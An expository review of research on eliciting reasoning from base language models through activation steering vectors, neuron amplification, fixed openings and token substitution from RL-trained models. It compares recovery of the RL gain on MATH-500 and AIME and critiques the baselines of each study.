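Steering can make a base model take steps that it would rarely choose by itself. It changes the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, which changes the next-token probabilities. The model's weights stay the same, but in most of the experiments the changes to the activations come from a model that has already learned to reason.

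### Adding a vector to the activations

The hidden state at each token is also known as the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds its own output to it, and the next-token probabilities depend on its value after the last layer. To steer the model, a researcher picks a layer and adds a vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the residual stream h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv.

The later layers then process h′ as they would any other input.

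*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to find v without training. The researcher records the model's activations on text that shows a behavior and on text that doesn't, then subtracts one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activations may still fail to produce the behavior. The alternative is to train v until the steered model predicts the desired text. A trained vector is more likely to work but harder to interpret, because training may have added something the model didn't already have.

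### The hybrid model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked whether a base model can carry out a reasoning model's steps if it gets a signal for which kind of step to take. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model supplies the signal. The first version of the paper appeared in October 2025, and they changed the method a good deal for the version published at the ICML conference in 2026. The revised hybrid takes four steps to build and run:

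1. **Sort the sentences.** The researchers average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its solutions. A small sparse autoencoder sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 kinds, depending on the model, and another language model names each kind after reading examples.
2. **Find where the models disagree.** The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions to about 9,800 questions, just over half of them from the MATH training set. The researchers mark every position where its most probable next token differs from the one in the solution, and the autoencoder assigns a kind to each position.
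3. **Train one vector per kind.** They train the vectors together with a small network that sets the strength, so that the steered base model predicts the reasoning model's token at the marked positions.
4. **Generate.** Both models read the response so far. Where they prefer different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine the kind of step, the network sets the strength, and the base model chooses its token with the vector added.

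The autoencoder in the first step compresses an activation vector x into a short list z with one entry per kind, and then reconstructs x from it:

z = TopK(W(x − b)), x̂ = Dz + b′.

TopK keeps the three largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and b′ to minimize ‖x − x̂‖². With so few entries available, each tends to represent a common type of sentence, such as one that performs a calculation or restates the question. The types are less distinct than you would expect from their names. In the first version, the directions for different types were nearly parallel, so the researchers measured distinctness by asking a language model how similar the written descriptions were.

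At position p, where the kind is c, the steered activation is

h′ = h + α(h, c) × V_c.

V_c is the vector for that kind, and α(h, c) is the strength, which the network computes from the base model's activations. For a base model with 1,536 numbers in its residual stream, the network's first layer alone has about 786,000 weights. But the network outputs only one number at a time, so it can't directly supply the content of a solution.

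One example uses Qwen2.5-32B, steered by a model made from it through RL. The problem gives a function f(x) = ax² + bx + c that stays between −1 and 1 for x from 0 to 1, and asks for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|. The steered model's output first gave 1, then included a comment that this looked too low and tested other values of a, b and c. It reached the correct answer, 17, with a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, but did not prove that this was the maximum. The base model alone got the problem wrong. Steering affected about 12% of the tokens.

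### RL-trained and distilled models

The revised study covers nine pairs of models. In four of them, the reasoning model comes from Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ), a project that applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models. For these four pairs, the hybrid recovered about 76% of the gain on average, with 5% to 12% of tokens steered. On MATH-500, it recovered only 50% to 60% for the 7B and 32B models, so the average depends on higher values for the smaller models or on other benchmarks.

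The average recovery was only about 8.5% for four other reasoning models that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The paper's abstract gives 11% for distilled models, which matches the average if QwQ-32B, a model trained with both SFT and RL, is included. The two averages imply a recovery of roughly 20% for QwQ-32B.

The next table shows how much steering each hybrid received on MATH-500 and which kinds of step were the most common.

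| Base model | Reasoning model | Tokens steered | Most common kinds, as a share of steered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ (RL) | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation 36%, declaring the answer 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ (RL) | 4.9% | Substitution and computation 19%, explanation 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ (RL) | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis 29%, calculation 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ (RL) | 12.2% | Calculation 37%, numeric steps 12% |
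| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-distilled | 12.0% | Prompting itself 23%, numeric computation 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled | 12.5% | Restating the question 23%, calculation 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-distilled | 12.9% | Restating the problem 82%, remarks on its own thinking 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-distilled | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions 41%, framing the problem 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ (SFT and RL) | 22.7% | Arithmetic 27%, checking in on its own thinking 18% |

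With the RL-trained models, steering mostly prompts ordinary work such as calculating and analysing. Reflection is not among the most common kinds of work it prompts for any of the four pairs.

Some of the recovery for the smallest models may come from answer format. For the 0.5B pair, more than a quarter of the steered tokens on MATH-500, and almost a third on GSM8K, are in sentences that state the final answer, typically with an answer tag, a box or a phrase such as "The answer is". The RL-trained model's prompt includes instructions to use that format and reason step by step, while the base model and the hybrid get only the question in a plain question-and-answer layout.

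Venhoff and colleagues chose the plain prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors and not from an instruction. This makes the result easier to interpret but the baseline weak. A vector can increase recovery just by getting the base model to write out its steps and state an answer, which a better prompt might also do.

### Changes since the first version

The first version reported recovery of up to 91% and had a different conclusion about distillation. It covered five pairs, four with R1-distilled models and one with QwQ. The scores below are in groups of three, for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model in that order.

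| Base model and reasoning model | GSM8K | Recovery | MATH-500 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, R1-distilled | 83.8, 80.8, 80.8% | None | 66.2, 68.4, 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-distilled | 37.8, 63.4, 83.4% | 56% | 27.8, 29.6, 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1-distilled | 90.8, 93.0, 94.2% | 65% | 59.1, 74.6, 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-distilled | 92.6, 94.4, 94.8% | 82% | 59.4, 74.6, 86.0% | 57% |
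| Qwen2.5-32B, QwQ | 92.6, 94.8, 96.4% | 58% | 63.4, 84.4, 86.4% | 91% |

The 82% recovery on GSM8K is a share of a gap of only 2.2 points. On MATH-500, the same base model scores 59.4% in one row and 63.4% in the next. Using the higher score as the baseline lowers recovery for the distilled 32B model from 57% to 50%.

The first version classed QwQ as an RL-trained model, and its 91% was the main support for the claim that RL mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. That version also suggested that distillation might work the same way. The revised version counts QwQ as a mixed case and bases the claim about RL on the four new ORZ pairs. It concludes that distillation adds skills that the base model lacks.

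The method for choosing tokens also changed. In the first version, the hybrid tried several steering strengths at each position and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. For the smaller models, it also varied how many earlier tokens received the vector, which made 50 combinations. With fewer combinations, recovery on MATH-500 fell from 58% to 39% for Qwen2.5-14B, and steering lowered Llama's score from 27.8% to 22.4%. Some of the recovery in the table therefore seems to depend on having the reasoning model select from many candidates.

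The revised hybrid sets the strength with the trained network instead. It also uses a plainer prompt and mostly mathematical training questions, whereas the first version trained its vectors on solutions to a broad multiple-choice test. Average recovery for the four distilled pairs was 34% on MATH-500 in the first version and about 8.5% across benchmarks in the revised one. With so many changes at once, the cause of the drop is unclear, but the drop does show that recovery for distilled models depends heavily on how the steering works.

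### How much a constant push achieves

The first hybrid also had a bias vector, which the researchers trained on randomly chosen reasoning text and added throughout the response. It was meant to capture general features of that text, such as writing in the first person. Venhoff and colleagues tested its contribution on the QwQ pair by removing or scrambling the other parts of the hybrid:

| Condition | MATH-500 | Recovery |
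|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Bias vector, with random vectors in place of the trained ones | 77.2% | 60% |
| Bias vector, with a randomly chosen kind at each token | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full hybrid | 84.4% | 91% |
| QwQ | 86.4% | 100% |

The bias vector alone produced 13.4 points of the hybrid's 21-point gain. It is the same at every token, so it contains no information about timing. The vectors for particular kinds of step added 7.6 points, but only when the reasoning model chose among them.

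Venhoff and colleagues take the random-kind result as evidence that timing is crucial, but the test also gives the base model the wrong kind of vector most of the time. Shuffling the kinds while keeping the same positions, and then shifting the positions while keeping the kinds, would separate the two effects. The random vectors may also be too weak a control. They all had a length of 1, and if the trained vectors were much longer, the random ones may hardly have changed the text.

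In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) measured how much adding a constant vector can improve accuracy when RL trains the vector. They froze all the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RL with checkable answers to train one vector, which they added to the output of a single layer at every token. They repeated this for each of the 28 layers. For comparison, they trained vectors at all layers together and, separately, ran ordinary RL on all the weights. The accuracies below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, sampled at temperature 1 unless marked greedy in the table.

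| Model | Average accuracy | Recovery, sampled baseline | Recovery, greedy baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, sampled | 14.3% | 0% | |
| Base, greedy | 24.8% | 36% | 0% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 51% | 24% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 40.1% | 87% | 81% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% | 97% | 95% |
| Ordinary RL | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |

A single vector, the same for every problem and token, recovered more than 80% of the gain with either baseline. Sinii and colleagues describe such results as an upper bound on what a vector at one layer can achieve, but the results show only what one training run achieved, and a better vector may exist. The results are still a useful target for directions found by other means.

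The baseline is weak here too. The base model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 with greedy decoding, far below the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got by giving it only the question. The vectors and ordinary RL may both have raised scores a good deal just by undoing the effect of an unsuitable prompt.

The last-layer vector supports this suspicion. No layer comes after it, so it acts almost directly on the scores that determine next-token probabilities, raising some tokens and lowering others by about the same amount every time. This matters most for tokens that are already plausible. If the vector multiplies a token's odds by 20, a probability of 1% becomes about 17%, but a probability of 0.001% becomes only 0.02%. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first token. When the researchers gave the unsteered base model "To" as its first word, accuracy rose by 10 to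 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain, so a fixed opening accounts for most of this vector's effect.

The vector one layer earlier also favored "To", but it changed later text too. It raised the probability of words that continue the work, such as "calculations" in place of "solution", and of newlines and code comment markers. Vectors in the middle layers worked best, but their effects are the hardest to explain. Their influence spreads out as it passes through the model, and by the later layers it no longer resembles the vectors learned there with RL.

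RL helped less on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Greedy decoding scored 21.5%, steering vectors at all layers 25.8% and ordinary RL 26.4%. A vector at one of the earlier layers scored 24.7%.

The vectors also work in some other models from the same family. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the instruction-tuned version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

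These vectors need no reasoning model during generation, but they need RL and an answer key beforehand, so they don't count as decoding with the base model alone. Adding the same vectors at every token produced most of the gain from this RL run, which shows that the model's existing weights determined when to calculate or check, without an outside signal.

### Does RL teach "when" and distillation "how"?

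Venhoff and colleagues explain the contrast between 76% and 8.5% by proposing that RL teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

Other evidence supports this. In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models given extra attempts caught up with RL-trained models but not with a distilled one. Meng and colleagues found denser changes after SFT than after RL. The hybrids also needed more steering for distilled models than for RL-trained ones, at 12% to 23% of tokens on MATH-500.

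Venhoff and colleagues concede that recovery may also be low because their vectors fit the distilled models badly. If a vector brings out a behavior, the base model must have been able to produce it with a small change to its activations, but a vector may fail either because the base model lacks the skill or because the researchers found the wrong vector.

With the Qwen2.5-14B pair, the hybrid often seems to have chosen the wrong vector. In the first version of the study, the pair's autoencoder sorted sentences into only five kinds. On MATH-500 in the revised study, 82% of the steered tokens received the vector for restating the problem, and nearly all the rest received the one for the model's remarks about its own thinking. Restating the problem is unlikely to have been the right next step at so many positions. The autoencoder learned to sort whole sentences by their average activations,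 but the hybrid applies it to single tokens, which may be much harder to classify.

The length limit makes the comparison harder still for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, but R1-distilled models averaged more than 3,500 tokens on MATH-500 in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The limit would cut off many such solutions before the answer, along with much of the late checking and changes of approach, and the vectors could not learn steps missing from the training text. The limit may also lower the reasoning model's score, which would shrink its gap with the base model and raise the share of that gap recovered for a given gain. It could therefore bias the result in either direction, and a test at 16,000 tokens or more would be a better comparison.

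The claim about RL has a different weakness. The RL-trained model takes part at every step: it reads the whole response, shows where the two models disagree, and selects the kind of vector. Akgül and colleagues found that where an RL-trained model prefers a different token, that token is usually the base model's second choice. Knowing where the models disagree might therefore be enough to produce many of the right tokens without any steering vectors. A hybrid that took the base model's second choice at every disagreement would show how much the vectors add.

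Copying the trained model's tokens at these positions recovered 90.5% of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiments. The hybrid gives the base model less information, a kind of step instead of a word, which makes its 50% to 60% on MATH-500 with the larger models more impressive. That result still measures what the base model can do under close guidance.

Zhang and colleagues propose, but did not run, a more direct test of the idea that RL teaches timing. One decoder would copy only the RL-trained model's reflective words, such as "Wait", at the positions where that model writes them. Another would insert the same words equally often according to a fixed rule. If timing matters, the first decoder should do much better.

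### A direction that works only after reasoning training

Backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another, is a good behavior for studying what distillation adds. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that triggers backtracking in Llama-3.1-8B and in the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

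The distilled model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the places where it backtracked. The researchers then had both models read these solutions. For each model, they averaged the activations at positions shortly before backtracking and subtracted the average over all the solutions, which gave one direction from each model. The best positions were about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

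Adding either direction to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the base model's direction worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither direction had this effect on the base model at any strength tested.

The effect in the distilled model doesn't come from simply making the word "wait" more likely. Ward and colleagues found that the base model's direction, if it acted directly on the output, would not significantly raise the scores of "wait" and "but". Directions computed from other kinds of sentence, such as those setting up the problem, had much less effect. But random noise had some effect, so the distilled model seems to start backtracking fairly easily.

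Ward and colleagues conclude that distillation gave an existing representation a new use. The base model already distinguishes the moments that precede backtracking, but only the distilled model backtracks in response. If so, distillation connected an internal state to a behavior in addition to teaching timing, and steering could not supply that connection.

The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which is very high for vectors with thousands of entries. But some similarity was expected, because one model was made from the other and both processed the same text. Directions for many other features might match just as well.

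The negative result for the base model also has limits. Ward and colleagues counted only "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed any backtracking that the base model expressed with different words. They tested only one pair of models, and the base model in that pair, Llama-3.1-8B, also responded poorly to fixed openings and, on MATH-500, to the first hybrid. A base model trained on many reasoning traces, such as Olmo-3-7B, might well respond to the same kind of direction. Even in the distilled model, the direction is only part of the mechanism, since the model sometimes backtracks when the direction is absent and often doesn't when it is present.

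Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap between what a model represents and what steering can change. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to play a game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target, backtracking when a sequence of moves fails. At every step, they used a program to check whether the target was still reachable.

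A linear classifier could read this kind of information from the model's activations. By the end of a solution, it distinguished right from wrong final answers with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then steered the model with directions from the classifier, with differences between average activations, and with vectors trained to make a correct answer more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's play. A tiny model trained on one game may not behave like a large one, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume a direction can control a model's behavior just because it can be read from the activations.

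### Amplifying selected neurons

In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the activations of individual neurons instead of adding a vector, and inserted "wait" at the same time. They call the method training-free because it adjusts no weights, but choosing the neurons requires a reasoning model and an answer key.

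The researchers collected 160 pairs of responses to MATH training problems. One response in each pair was correct, longer than 1,000 tokens and contained phrases such as "let me double check". The other was wrong, shorter and had no such phrases. The responses came from an R1-distilled model and an instruction-tuned one. The researchers ran the base model on both responses in each pair and selected the 150 neurons whose activity differed most. These neurons could be related to length, checking, correctness or just DeepSeek-R1's style, because the two responses in a pair differ in all of these ways.

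During generation, the method inserts "wait" after a sentence that contains at least five digits, then leaves the next four sentences alone. It multiplies each selected neuron's activation by

1 + α × (0.17 − 0.033 × log(t − 0.997)),

where t is the number of tokens since "wait" and α is 4. The numbers in the formula come from the activity of Qwen2.5-7B's own neurons after that word. The multiplier is about 2.4 at the first token, 1.4 at the tenth and 1.1 at the hundredth.

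Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately on MATH-500. In the constant version, the multiplier doesn't depend on the distance from "wait".

| Change during generation | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| "Wait" only | 30.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| Constant amplification only | 28.6% | 69.2% | 64.2% |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 29.2% | 66.4% | 62.6% |
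| "Wait" and fading amplification | 31.2% | 72.0% | 76.0% |

Inserting "Wait" alone lowered accuracy on all three models, as fixed insertion rules often do. With fading amplification, the full method beat the unmodified model by 0.4, 2.8 and 8 points. The gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is large but surprisingly sensitive to the fading, since the same word with constant amplification scored 13.4 points lower. The paper gives no error estimates for these scores, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

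The other benchmarks are small. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.0% to 57.5% on 40 competition problems, a gain of five, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed at 65.0%. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B gained eleven correct answers and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained eight.

The method did not produce long chains of thought, despite the paper's title. Average length on MATH-500 rose from 328 to 369 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and from 382 to 441 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while distilled models write thousands of tokens. The share of responses with reflective phrases rose from 10% to 49% for Qwen2.5-7B, but "wait" counts as one of these phrases, so the method raises this figure just by inserting the word.

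## Comparing the methods on the same problems

The recovery figures for the methods mostly come from different models, benchmarks and baselines, so they cannot be used to rank them. Zhang and colleagues compared some of the methods more directly by running power sampling, a fixed opening, rules for inserting reflective words, and token substitution on one base model, with the same problems, prompt and length limit. They did not test steering or branching over first tokens.

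### The protocol and the results

The base model is Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers trained it with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a large set of mathematics problems, without supervised fine-tuning first. They removed training problems that also appear in the 2022 or 2023 AIME, and used held-out training problems to choose which checkpoint to keep.

The test consists of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Each method generated 16 responses per problem, with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 8,192 tokens. RL-REPLACE uses the RL-trained model's top token wherever it differs from the base model's, and the base model generates all other tokens.

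| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.84% | 24.17% | −2% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| "Alright, I" as the opening | 11.61% | 35.00% | 17% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreement positions | 14.74% | 36.67% | 51% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 43.33% | 90.5% |
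| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |
| Rule that forces "Wait" | 4.48% | 20.83% | Negative |
| Rule that forces "Re" | 4.32% | 10.83% | Negative |
| Both rules | 2.29% | 8.33% | Negative |
| "Re" made more likely (two strengths) | 8.54%, 8.49% | 24.17%, 24.17% | Negative |

RL added only 9.3 points, so small errors in the scores change recovery a lot. In repeated runs, the base model scored between about 8.2% and 10.3%. With the other scores unchanged, recovery for "Alright" would range from 33% to 45%.

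### Power sampling on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested full power sampling separately, using Karan and Du's settings and eight runs per problem. It did not consistently beat ordinary sampling on AIME, and it did no better than greedy decoding overall.

| Model and problems | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2022–2024 | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |
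| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% |

Over all 120 problems, the 4B model averages 11.7% with greedy decoding, 9.9% with ordinary sampling and 10.9% with power sampling. Power sampling therefore recovers about 11% of the gain over ordinary sampling, but none of the gain over greedy decoding.

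The sampler seems to work less well on long responses. On AIME, 22.4% of its responses had no final answer, compared with 12.2% for ordinary sampling, and 13.1% ended in repetition, compared with 6.7%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may favour it too. The settings may also have been too weak for this task. The sampler divided the 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks of 512, whereas the original experiments used blocks of 192, so each token got fewer rounds of revision.

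On MATH-500, power sampling beat ordinary sampling by 2.4 to 3.5 points on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, or 18%, 19% and 27% of the gain from RL. Measured against greedy decoding instead, the shares are 13%, 27% and 23%. Karan and Du's scores imply much higher shares for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 61% to 87%. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, since Karan and Du used a temperature of 1 for ordinary sampling. Power sampling also improved scores less in this comparison, which is consistent with the small gain that Zhou and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B-Base.

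The extra accuracy on MATH-500 did not come from solving new problems. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and it missed ten that ordinary sampling solved.

The researchers also tried applying power sampling only where the base and RL-trained models were likely to differ most. To find these positions, they trained a classifier on six measurements from the base model, including its entropy and the gap between its two most probable tokens. Given one of the 10% of positions with the largest divergence and one other position, the classifier ranked the first higher about 97% of the time, compared with about 95% for entropy alone. Although the classifier identified these positions well, applying power sampling only there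 did not improve accuracy, and pass@16 fell by almost six points.

### The opening and the choices after it

The 35% recovery for "Alright" is less certain than the other positive results, and the paper gives no interval for it. Adding "I", another word from the RL-trained model's usual opening, halved the recovery for no obvious reason. In another test, the base model wrote its first 100 tokens greedily and then sampled as usual. Starting that greedy text with "Alright" added about 1.2 points, or 13% of the RL gain. The opening helped in all three comparisons, but its effect could be anywhere from an eighth of the RL gain to a third or more.

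Some of that effect may come from the prompt's chat layout, which the base model often continued instead of starting a solution. In the RL-REPLACE runs, the base model's most probable first token was "To" for 52% of responses and "Assistant" for 43%. Starting with "Alright" avoids the "Assistant" opening, and a plainer prompt might do the same.

At disagreement positions, RL-REPLACE both stops sampling at random and uses the RL-trained model's choice of token. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening and inserted the base model's own top token at each disagreement position. This scored 1.5 points more than the opening alone, a difference no larger than the variation between runs, and 3.7 points less than RL-REPLACE. Most of the gain beyond the opening therefore depends on which token the RL-trained model prefers. A further control, greedy decoding throughout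 after "Alright", would show whether using the RL-trained model to find the positions matters.

RL-REPLACE scored 5.2 points more than "Alright" alone (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6). This difference is more than half of the RL gain. The later tokens may work partly because of the opening, so their contributions are not independent.

A high recovery for RL-REPLACE is unsurprising, because with greedy decoding everywhere it would match the RL-trained model by design, like the oracle that Akgül and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues therefore use it as a reference for the other methods. They also measure how much the tokens taken from the RL-trained model change the rest of the response. Only about 4% of the tokens, or some 250 per response, came from that model, but the average response nearly doubled in length to 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's average. Compared with the base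 model, accuracy rose on 47 of the 120 problems and fell on four.

The replacements made up 6.0% of tokens in the first tenth of a response, where they were most frequent, and still made up 3% to 4% throughout the second half. On MATH-500, RL-REPLACE recovered 107% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B, so it works on more than one model and on problems outside AIME.

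### Why the rules for reflective words failed

RL made the model write "Wait" far more often. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the RL-trained model with simple rules, based on patterns in where its output differs from the base model's. One rule replaced a section heading with "Wait" when the heading came straight after a block of formulas. Another used a similar trigger to insert "Re", the start of words such as "Re-examining". Both rules ran without the RL-trained model, and each cut accuracy by more than half.

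The milder version added 2 or 4 to the score of "Re" before sampling, which multiplies its odds by about 7 or 55 at a temperature of 1. Accuracy was about 1.5 points below the base model's, which could be noise, and was almost the same at both strengths.

One successful RL-REPLACE response shows what the rules miss. The problem (AIME 2025, number 4) asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

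12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives two families of solutions. The response counted 51 pairs in one and 67 in the other, 118 in total. The base model's top token here would have started a new section, but the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The base model wrote most of the check for overlap that followed. The check showed that (0, 0) belonged to both families, and the response corrected the total to 117. The base model alone had failed this problem in all 16 attempts, answering 118 in two of them.

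That response contains 84 tokens from the RL-trained model. Only one of them is "Wait", and it came just after a mistake. A rule that applies at every heading after a formula would also interrupt solutions that were going well, because such a heading usually marks an ordinary transition.

Reflective words also made up a small share of the replacements in RL-REPLACE. The researchers classified 9,099 replacements in 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed to solve in 16 attempts. About 75% were ordinary changes of wording, and 12% concerned mathematical formatting. Opening words, pause words and the prefix "Re" together made up 2.6%. Another 202 replacements changed a number. For example, in a game where players may remove one or four tokens, the base model was about to write that a player removes two, and the RL-trained model's "four" replaced it. Inserting a fixed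 word could not have made that correction. The counts do not show which replacements affected the answer, though, and many of the wording changes may not have.

Even a well-timed "Wait" may not help if the model doesn't then correct its mistake. In another problem, four points on a hyperbola form a rhombus centred at the origin. The response placed the diagonals on the coordinate axes without justification. A borrowed "Wait" led the base model to generate text questioning this assumption, but the model kept it and answered 959 instead of 480.

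A different rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and accuracy fell to 6.25%. The rule left 77% of responses unchanged, but when it inserted the word once, it often did so again, sometimes ten times. All 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong, although the RL-trained model uses the word 5.7 times on average. Responses that were already going badly may have triggered the rule more often, so this pattern alone doesn't prove that repetition caused the errors, but the drop in overall accuracy does show that the rule was harmful. Combining a forced "Wait" with the "Alright" opening lowered accuracy further, to 0.26% (five correct responses out of 1,920).

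These results rule out several crude ways of timing the word, but a trained classifier or a rule that uses the base model's entropy might time it better.

### More problems solved in many attempts

RL-REPLACE responses are more varied than the RL-trained model's. Among 16 responses to a problem, there were on average 9.7 distinct versions of the first 300 characters, compared with 3.2 for the RL-trained model and 15.6 for the base model. To test whether this variety helps solve more problems, Zhang and colleagues drew 256 responses per problem with RL-REPLACE and 512 each from the RL-trained and base models.

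| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model | RL-REPLACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
| 128 | 52.50% | 57.10% | 60.96% |
| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

At 256 attempts, RL-REPLACE leads the RL-trained model by 6.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0. The evidence for its 5.9-point lead over the base model is weaker because the interval, from −0.3 to 10.7, includes zero. The pattern is similar for Qwen3-8B, where RL-REPLACE solves 72.5% of the problems at least once, the RL-trained model 66.8% and the base model 68.3%.

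Two checks make simpler explanations for RL-REPLACE's lead less likely. Using the RL-trained model for 92% of whole responses and the base model for the rest gave the same pass@1 as RL-REPLACE but a pass@256 of only 61.45%, so the benefit depends on mixing the models within a response. Changing the RL-trained model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 lowered its pass@256.

However, the table compares equal numbers of attempts, and RL-REPLACE's coverage advantage disappears at equal computation because it has to run both models for every token. The run with 256 attempts took about 1,012 GPU-hours. Based on average response lengths, one RL-REPLACE attempt takes about 1.9 times as much computation as an attempt by the RL-trained model and 3.8 times as much as one by the base model. RL-REPLACE solves 61.0% of the problems with 128 attempts, while the RL-trained model solves 61.4% with 256 attempts, which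 take about the same computation. The base model does better than both at equal computation, since its 256 attempts take about as much as 67 with RL-REPLACE, which solves only about 55% with 64.

The result still suggests that a model can keep most of the useful choices RL taught it without losing so much variety. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that RL created solutions the base model could never have written. They found eight problems that RL-REPLACE solved and neither model did in 16 attempts, but they had picked these problems because RL-REPLACE had succeeded on them. With 256 attempts, RL-REPLACE's accuracy on the eight fell from 9.4% to 3.6%.

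### Why the opening recovers less here

A fixed opening recovered about a third of the gain in this study. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, it recovered nearly all of the gain for Qwen3-14B and for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500. The studies differ in several ways, and the available tests cover only some of these differences.

Both groups used Qwen3-4B-Base, but their baseline scores for it are very different. The openings Wang and colleagues found for this model begin with "To".

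| Benchmark | Wang et al., free generation | Wang et al., fixed opening | Zhang et al., free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.9% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.4% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.5% | 10.3% | 9.8% |

With a fixed opening, the model did about as well in the first study as it did without any help in the second. The sampling settings were the same, so the prompts probably explain much of this. For this model, most of the gain from the opening in the first study was already present in the second study's baseline. The same may be partly true of Qwen3-14B. Without an opening, it scored only 10.1% and 7.6% on the two AIME sets, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored about 20% on both in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

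Wang and colleagues tested whether problem difficulty affects recovery by using the same opening on easy and hard benchmarks. Recovery was about half as high on AIME as on MATH-500 for Olmo-3-7B but did not fall much for Qwen3-14B, so harder problems don't always reduce recovery much. Zhang and colleagues ran the "Alright" test only on AIME, so it is unclear whether the word would recover more on MATH-500 in their setting.

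**Strength of the RL-trained model.** Zhang and colleagues trained on about three times as many sampled responses as Wang and colleagues did, and on different problems. Their version of Qwen3-4B scored about 23% on each of the two recent AIME sets, compared with 15% and 11% for the other group's version. A stronger target lowers recovery even if the opening adds just as much. The AIME results line up with this explanation:

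| Base model | RL training | Recovery on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 300 steps on MATH problems | 121% (2024), 96% (2025) |
| Olmo-3-32B | 300 steps on MATH problems | 110% (2024), 76% (2025) |
| Olmo-3-7B | The Allen Institute's released model | 49% (2024), 60% (2025) |
| Qwen3-4B | 460 steps on DAPO-Math-17k | 35% (2022–2025) |

Recovery is highest for the two models with the short RL run on MATH. But those are also the two largest models, so the table cannot separate the effect of the training from the effect of model size. Nobody has varied the RL run while keeping the base model, prompt and opening fixed on AIME.

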